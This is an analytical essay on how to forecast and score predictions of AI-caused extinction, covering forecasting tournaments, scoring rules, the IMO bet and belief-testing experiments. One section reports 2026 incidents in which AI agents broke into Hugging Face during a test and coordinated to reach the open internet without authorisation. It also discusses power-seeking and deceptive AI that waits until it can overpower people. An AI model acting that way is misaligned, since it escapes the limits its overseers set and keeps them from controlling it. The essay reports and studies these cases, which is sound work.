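Better questions may exist, since participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these. A deeper problem, according to the LessWrong essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so one list of questions may miss what divides them. They can also understand the same question differently. Asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a believer may imagine a machine holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a program that only technically meets the definition.

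### Questions that would tell a forecaster the most

The institute also tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, one at a time (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interviewee named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

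McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn by finding out whether the catastrophe happens, which is the maximum. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot, so a shocking event that almost nobody expects scores poorly. These five questions scored highest in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites.

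| Subject of the question | Deadline | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's basic freedoms, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI | 2030 | 1.68% |
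| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Making a pathogen that could cause extinction becomes feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of the ten popular questions scored only 0.28%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That is a real improvement, but even the best question that anyone can answer by 2030 would provide less than 4% of what a forecaster wants to know. The scores come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical, who made difficult judgements quickly. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether developers had solved alignment, and less about concrete harm. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus, now lets anyone forecast four of the most informative events.

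### The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky published odds on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI scored high enough for gold by solving five of the six problems.

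The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had agreed beforehand that Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit if an AI won gold. A bit is the amount of information that doubles the odds, so an onlooker who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and the onlooker's probability for Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

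That is a modest victory, since both men had thought gold unlikely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's views much either way. The result also depended on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 contest, warned that a gold medal would mean much less if the problems happened to suit AI systems.

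The terms also caused some confusion. Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market about the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest, though the two men had also talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025. This mattered little because the results came in July, but if an AI had reached the standard in November, they would have had to argue about who had won.

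The bet was about the pace of progress. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. The pace matters to the catastrophe forecast because people have less time to find and correct faults if progress is abrupt. But Christiano is also a believer, with a p(doom) of 10 to 20%, so the bet wasn't between a believer and a sceptic. He had written in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but that update concerned when the technology would arrive, not whether it would kill anyone.

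The superforecasters, who were more sceptical about extinction, did worse on this question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they had put the chance of an AI winning gold by then at 2.3%, while experts had put it at 8.6%, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1 in the experts' favour.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* contains many more predictions to check. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, a development that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen in reality. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but anyone could check the grades because they had published the predictions beforehand.

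Few forecasters overestimated the speed of recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

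These results count against sceptics who thought AI progress was mostly hype, but they don't test the claim that AI will kill everyone. The same events lead up to both of *AI 2027*'s endings, so even if all of them happened, the likelihood ratio between survival and extinction would be 1.

If believers' forecasts about capabilities come true, some sceptics should still raise their p(doom), depending on why it was low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sceptic gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, for a total of 2%. Another gives it a 90% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it does, for a total of 1.8%. If rapid progress convinces both that superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive this century, the first sceptic's estimate rises to almost 20%, but the second's rises only to about 2%.

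The institute leaves open how far accuracy about AI capabilities in 2030 should count in favour of someone's estimate for 2100. It should probably count for something, because a person who has badly misjudged what AI can do may also misjudge the harm it could do. But extending a trend in test scores takes different knowledge from working out what goals training produces, so success at the first is only weak evidence of knowledge about the second.

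### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave more direct evidence about how AI systems behave. A Bloomberg article, published in translation by the Greek news site insider.gr, describes the best known. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later reported that hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, had coordinated to reach the open internet. According to the article, believers had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and these events made their fears widely known.

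Believers had predicted this kind of behaviour in writing, though mostly without dates. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made a similar prediction in a 2022 paper about agents trained by reward. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an AI in early 2027 that could break into servers and install copies of itself there, but left open whether it would want to.

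The participants in the adversarial collaboration came closer to giving dated odds. Besides the question about METR, they considered whether developers would try by 2030 to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million to build, after it had sought power. The median believer gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%, so if it happens, it will favour the believers by 6 to 1. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle either question by itself, because breaking into a company's systems falls short of surviving there and evading shutdown, and stopping a test falls short of destroying a model. But believers had thought this kind of event more likely than sceptics had, so a reader should move somewhat towards their view of how AI agents behave. Nobody can say how far, because neither side had written down odds for this event, and any odds they gave now would be biased by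 hindsight.

A believer can read the incidents as a small example of the mechanism, because the agents pursued a task by means nobody had authorised and the people in charge found out afterwards. A sceptic can read them as a computer security failure that killed nobody and that developers could learn from. In his September letter, Pinker counted poorly constrained agents among the real dangers. That fits the sceptic's reading, but he wrote the letter after the incidents, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

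Each reading has some basis. The incidents make one of Carlsmith's six premises more credible, that AI systems in use will seek power in ways their makers didn't intend. They provide much less evidence for another, that this power-seeking would grow until humanity had permanently lost control. The incidents also fit the long middle range that Barnett and colleagues expect.

If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers can correct faults as they appear, serious break-ins should become rarer relative to how much people use agents. If the trouble lies in the goals that training produces, break-ins should recur in new forms as agents become more capable. In an invented example, a sceptic might give a 70% chance, and a believer 30%, that there will be fewer serious break-ins per million hours of use in 2028 than in 2026. An outside auditor would have to count them, because companies have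 reasons not to report every case. The believer would also have to say beforehand whether a fall in the rate would count against the forecast. Otherwise the believer could explain it away by saying that the agents had learned to hide.

### Smaller disasters as indicators

Forecasters can also consider disasters that would kill some people but leave survivors who could record the deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Harford described. Every week, several leading AI models search the web and give probabilities with short explanations. They forecast harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Harford sees an advantage in including the smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn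 something about the larger risks.

Some critics of p(doom) accept part of this approach. In an essay from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts and considers its work extremely valuable. They object to forecasts of extinction because the numbers are unreliable, not to forecasting in general. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates for a smaller AI disaster and for one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The experts put the chance of the larger disaster at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

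To estimate how often large disasters happen from how often small ones do, we have to assume how the two rates are related. For many hazards, the number of events that kill at least *x* people falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^*a*. The larger *a* is, the rarer large disasters are compared with small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes one disaster a year that kills at least a thousand people. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as large. If *a* is 1, we should expect one every 800,000 years. If *a* is 0.5, that falls to one every 900 years, and if it is 0.3, to one every 59 years. We couldn't work out which value is right from a few years of small disasters.

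The calculation also assumes that small and large disasters have the same causes. This is plausible for accidents and for criminals who use AI to make weapons, since either can cause disasters of many sizes. It is much less plausible for the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat everyone. Such an AI would cause no small disasters, so their absence would be almost no evidence against the forecast. But a believer who relies on this mechanism can't treat every fatal accident as evidence for it.

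Believers also disagree among themselves about what a smaller disaster would mean. The institute's adversarial collaboration included a question about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When believers spent about ten minutes on the question, their median forecast for the later catastrophe, if those events happened, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on another version, it was 17%, below their initial 25%. Deaths on that scale would suggest AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into controlling it. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1.3% on the longer version.

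Another weakness of AIRO is that it relies on AI models to make unusual kinds of forecast. These models now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. AIRO needs conditional forecasts to estimate how the risks would change if AI progress sped up or slowed down.

Human experts have made a bolder forecast about nearer disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts, assembled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of no such catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the panel's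 answers is probably higher, but several years without a catastrophe would still be evidence against its forecast. A catastrophe would be harder to interpret, because the panel's definition covers a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud that cost more than $100 billion would fulfil the forecast, but it would be very weak evidence that AI is going to kill everyone.

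## Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters eventually learn the outcome of an ordinary question, and over many questions anyone can see who forecasts well. People who disagree about extinction can't compare records this way, so researchers have looked for a substitute.

### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments commonly use a rule that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

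Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the ceasefire has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she has a 70% chance of scoring 0.09 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.49, which averages 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, the average worsens to 0.25.

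If a forecaster has answered enough questions, we can also check their calibration, meaning how closely their probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. *Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with philosophy and AI, points out that such a record describes the forecaster's general method but doesn't show whether any single forecast is reliable.

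### Why the score fails for extinction

A forecaster can receive a score for predicting that AI will kill everyone only if people survive. The outcome is then 0, so the Brier score, where lower is better, is the square of the forecast probability. Forecasters get the best score by reporting 0%, even if they privately believe the risk is 50%. Brier scoring therefore encourages people to understate the risk of extinction, even though it encourages honesty about events such as a ceasefire.

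Honest forecasters would learn little from their scores either. If people are alive in 2100, someone who gave extinction a 3% chance will score 0.0009, and someone who gave it 0.38% will score about 0.00001. That difference is roughly what a forecaster would add to their score by saying 79.8% instead of 80% about a ceasefire that then happened.

We would need many similar cases to tell the two forecasts apart. Imagine 100 independent civilisations that each develop AI. If the risk to each is 3%, the chance that all of them survive is about 5%. If the risk is 0.38%, the chance is about 68%. If all 100 survived, that would be good evidence for the lower figure, but we can observe only one civilisation.

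The Cosmos Institute says that superforecasters became well calibrated on questions with short deadlines, plenty of precedents and a chance to correct mistakes. It concludes that their record on elections and wars is no evidence that the probability they give an unprecedented event is accurate. That may be too strong, but nobody has shown that the skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

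*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgements. This four-step method, called reciprocal scoring, comes from *Reciprocal Scoring*, a 2021 preprint by Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and others.

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into independent groups.
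2. Each forecaster studies the question and submits a number, knowing that the aim is to match the median of the other group's forecasts.
3. The organisers pay each forecaster according to how close that number came to the other group's median.
4. They use the median of the submitted forecasts as their estimate of the answer.

The method assumes that a forecaster's best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to study the question carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The lazy answer is 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they could win by all answering 0. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number,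 those two can win only by doing the modelling too.

The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten figures for the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that its five most accurate members would win $100 each. They offered another group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told a control group that a random draw would decide who won the prizes. They also tested 17 superforecasters, who competed on accuracy.

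The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average. A more negative number means greater accuracy. The first measure uses only each person's central estimate, while the second uses the whole range of values they thought likely.

| Group | People | Central estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
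| Rewarded for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central estimates, people rewarded for matching the panel did as well as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did clearly better than the control group. On the whole range, those rewarded for accuracy did slightly but significantly better. Reciprocal scoring therefore reduced accuracy only a little on these questions.

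The test was easier than predicting extinction in one important respect, because the participants were trying to match superforecasters who had recent data and were themselves trying to match reality. In a tournament about extinction, each group tries to match the other's forecasts, and neither ever learns the answer.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that each forecaster receives information centred on the truth, with errors that differ from person to person. Such errors largely cancel out in the median. But if the forecasters all relied on the same flawed source, their errors don't cancel, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for agreeing.

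As a made-up example, suppose a careful reading of the evidence supports a 10% risk, but everyone has read the same mistaken report and says 1%. A forecaster who finds the mistake and reports 10% will probably lose the prize to someone who repeats the 1%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic has an incentive to report their optimism as her own belief. They answer that nobody would expect people with strong records to be biased towards optimism. That is reasonable for elections, but believers and sceptics about extinction disagree partly about whether skilled forecasters share a bias.

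They also consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article and ignores it because the other side probably hasn't seen it. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams are therefore good at finding information that one person would miss, but their members can all read the same article and misjudge it in the same way.

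### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

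As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, and the experts in its last row are the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
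| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the third from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Irish Times cited the 0.38% figure, which is the median for the superforecasters only. The AI experts' median was about eight times as high.

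Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they ran little risk of embarrassment on such distant questions. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A believer who expects the danger to arrive late would do the same, so this is weak evidence of bias. It is harder to explain why the same participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

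The discussion may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who noticed nobody in his group with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he couldn't get colleagues who suspected AI progress was hype to look closely at it. A participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten complained instead that most of the worried people he met understood machine learning only superficially. Another said that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. These are a few people's recollections, but the institute took the problem seriously enough to run the smaller adversarial collaboration the following year.

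The choice of participants could also have widened the gap. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A broader sample of AI experts might therefore have given a figure other than 3%.

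Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. This favours the low estimates if reciprocal scoring, which measures that skill, identifies the people with the best judgement. But the superforecasters scored higher than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have predicted each other's answers well without knowing more about AI.

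Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. After reading the results, he reluctantly lowered it to between 20% and 25%. He found the superforecasters' record hard to dismiss, but was unimpressed by their reported arguments.

### Which participants were right by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

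The groups scored similarly overall but differed widely on AI. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the progress that later occurred on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
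| Gold-level score at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Multiplying the experts' advantage across the four questions gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in their favor. That exaggerates the evidence, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who misjudged that improvement would have missed every question.

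The superforecasters did better on green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology.

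Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. A reader therefore can't use short-run accuracy to choose between 0.38% and 3%. The results also don't show that short-run skill is irrelevant, because there were only 38 questions and many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

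The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI should still affect how we read their 0.38%. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070 was 13%. If such AI did arrive by then, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%. Someone who accepts the rest of their judgement but now considers such AI nearly certain should therefore raise the estimate to roughly 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and none of the 38 answers tested that directly.

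More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about the pace of AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026 with a new preface. They describe three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

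A forecaster can reason inductively, from past cases. Car insurers do this. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it used, which is good enough for setting premiums. People have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these cases shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of cases also changes the estimate far more than it does in insurance, as the estimates based on past technological alarms showed.

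A forecaster can deduce a probability from a theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at two in three because he has worked out what the suspect is looking for and where it could be. Scientists can similarly estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by combining physics with a record of past impacts, but there is no such theory of AI.

That leaves subjective probability, a measure of how confident someone feels. Its rules require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so one person can put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 90% without either breaking a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on such a feeling makes it look like the result of a method. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models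 openly. They have no objection to academic forecasts, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a p(doom) of 10% lacks the support that an insurer's 10% has, but their argument applies equally to an estimate of 0.38%. A government that rejects the high estimates as guesses can't consistently cite the low ones as reassurance.

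### Whether the spread shows ignorance

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy*, a book on prediction and power, argues that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", as quoted in the Irish Times. She contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance that AI kills most of humanity at 30.5%. The Cosmos Institute similarly argues that if cardiologists looked at the same scans and put a patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, we would doubt that they had any expertise in the matter.

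The estimates differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. The nine forecasters' question ran to 2200, a century longer than the superforecasters', and also counted catastrophes that left 5,000 or more survivors. A commenter on the institute's summary compared the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe with a 25% estimate from Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters. But Samotsvety was estimating the chance that misaligned AI takes over, which could happen without killing a tenth of humanity, as the superforecasters' question required.

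These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so some skilled people must be badly wrong. That doesn't make every estimate worthless. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she must have a reason to prefer their number, and she would have to defend that reason just as a believer would. Knowing little about a danger is also a poor reason to feel safe from it.

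### Deciding without a number

The strongest reply to these critics is that people have to act whether or not they state a probability, and their actions imply a rough estimate of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could spend $40 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a disaster whose harm it values at $40 trillion. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that declines acts as though the risk is lower, unless it doubts that the measure would work or thinks it has no right to impose it. Officials who refuse to discuss the probability still make this judgement, but other people can't examine it.

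In this example, both 0.38% and 3% are above the threshold, so the superforecasters and the experts would give the same advice. If the measure cost $400 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and they would disagree. A rough probability can therefore be enough to decide on a cheap precaution but too imprecise to decide on an expensive one.

The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and demand visible results before spending more. This is sensible, but they still have to decide how much to spend, which depends on whether they think the danger is remote. The institute has a better objection to calculations that multiply a tiny, untestable probability by the value of all human life and get a result that outweighs everything else. A forecaster can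 use them to justify almost any policy by choosing the probability.

The reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that any published p(doom) is accurate or provide the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand.

### How to read a published p(doom)

A reader can use a p(doom) to judge roughly how worried its author is and to check whether it fits the author's other claims. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving this century can't consistently think there is a 40% chance that it will kill everyone by 2100. Readers can also see later whether the author changed the number when the evidence changed, which is hard to tell from words like "preposterous" or "terrifying".

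An estimated probability of AI catastrophe is not a measured frequency, and the difference between 12% and 15% means little. A forecaster's good record on other questions is only a weak reason to trust the estimate, since accuracy in the forecasting tournament wasn't associated with either high or low estimates of catastrophe. Averaging many guesses doesn't produce a measurement either. The Cosmos Institute gives a mean of about 14% for surveyed AI researchers, but a few extreme answers can dominate a mean. If nine people say 1% and one says 99%, the mean is 10.8%, though none of them gave an answer close to that.

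The way researchers ask the question can matter more than any of this. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees guessed in a comment on its announcement that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

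## Checking whether believers act on the forecast

The wording of a question can change people's answers so much that their actions may be a better guide to their beliefs than the numbers they give. Someone who says that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone may sincerely think so, or may have another reason for saying it.

People may state a forecast without acting on it for several reasons. One is marketing. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look powerful and their everyday harms look minor. Another is group loyalty. People repeat a forecast because their friends believe it and doubting it would lower their standing. People may also half believe the forecast, much as a smoker can accept that cigarettes kill and still smoke.

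| Explanation | When the person makes the forecast | What they choose in private, with money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere conviction | To any audience, even when it costs them something | What the stated probability recommends |
| Marketing | Mainly to customers, investors and officials, and less often when it hurts sales | What a sceptic would choose |
| Group loyalty | Mainly when other members are listening | What a sceptic would choose |
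| Half-held belief | Whenever someone asks | What a sceptic would choose, perhaps without noticing the conflict |

Marketing is a poor explanation for why many people in this dispute warn of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would stop companies from building superintelligence, and police have arrested members of Stop AI for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Marketing is a more plausible motive for people who work at AI companies or own shares in them. But a company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, so a commercial interest doesn't prove that anyone is lying. The same goes for sceptics with a commercial interest, such as the founders of Mechanize.

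### Five dollars now or $500 after Judgment Day

Economists once had an unusually good chance to observe how believers in the end of the world made private choices about money. Harold Camping, an American radio host, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, leave everyone else to suffer on Earth, and destroy the world on 21 October. Camping's Christian network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

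If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May to both the saved and the damned. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that used this to measure his followers' beliefs. The researchers recruited followers outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also expect Judgment Day, but hold that nobody can know the date.

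1. Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather receive in four weeks than $5 that day. The smallest amount they circled was their cutoff.
2. A researcher flipped one or more coins to decide whether the choice would count. Some participants had a 50% chance that it would, and others had a 6% chance.
3. If the choice counted, the researcher drew a ball. Participants who had circled that amount got a check for it that they couldn't cash for four weeks. The others got a $5 check they could cash immediately.

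Because the ball determined the size of the later payment, participants couldn't get a better offer by exaggerating their cutoff. They also made their choices privately, and the researchers didn't record their names.

The researchers surveyed 27 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists. They excluded four people from the first group: a mother who had discussed the experiment with her daughter, the daughter, and two visitors who turned out not to be followers. Of the remaining 23, all but one preferred $5 immediately to any later amount up to $500. The exception's cutoff was $200. The Adventists' median cutoff was $7, which is in line with the ordinary impatience found in laboratory studies.

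We can use the Adventists' impatience to estimate how strongly Camping's followers believed him. The Adventists valued a dollar in four weeks at about 5/7, or 71 cents today. If the followers were equally impatient, someone who was indifferent between $5 now and $500 later must have believed in the prophecy with a probability of:

1 − 5 / (0.71 × 500) = 98.6%

This is a minimum, because the experiment offered nothing above $500. The vast majority of the followers had told the researchers they were certain, and their choices matched.

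Group loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because other members couldn't see what anyone chose. Partial belief wouldn't explain the result either, because anyone who doubted the prophecy even slightly had good reason to circle the larger amounts. But the sums were small. By the researchers' figures, someone who accepted every amount above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted, so followers whose choice had a 50% chance of counting gave up about $37 on average. They might have behaved differently if offered $500,000. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form, and the 23 who remained were committed enough to attend Camping's Bible study. Some may also have refused the later money because accepting it would have felt like betraying God, however likely they thought the prophecy was.

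### Why the experiment wouldn't work on an AI forecast

The Adventists show how hard it is to test an undated belief. On average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, yet they treated money much as anyone else would. Their behavior was consistent with that belief. Spread evenly over 40 years, a 40% chance comes to about 0.1% in any four-week period, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a sincere Adventist from one who was only pretending to believe.

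Hubinger's forecast has the same problem. At 10% per decade, the risk in any four weeks is about 0.08%, which again would raise the cutoff by less than a cent. Shlegeris's forecast of 20% within a year would raise it by only about 12 cents, even if every outcome he had in mind made money worthless.

The experiment worked on Camping's followers because they had a date and were nearly certain of it. If they had given the 21 May prediction only a 20% chance, their cutoffs should have risen from $7 to $8.75. With so few participants, the researchers could hardly have detected that difference.

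A longer delay would make the belief matter more, but it would also give people other reasons to prefer money now, such as needing it sooner or doubting that the researchers would still be around to pay.

### Paying the believer in advance

A believer who wins a bet on the end of the world can't collect afterwards, so the sceptic pays first. The believer can spend the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

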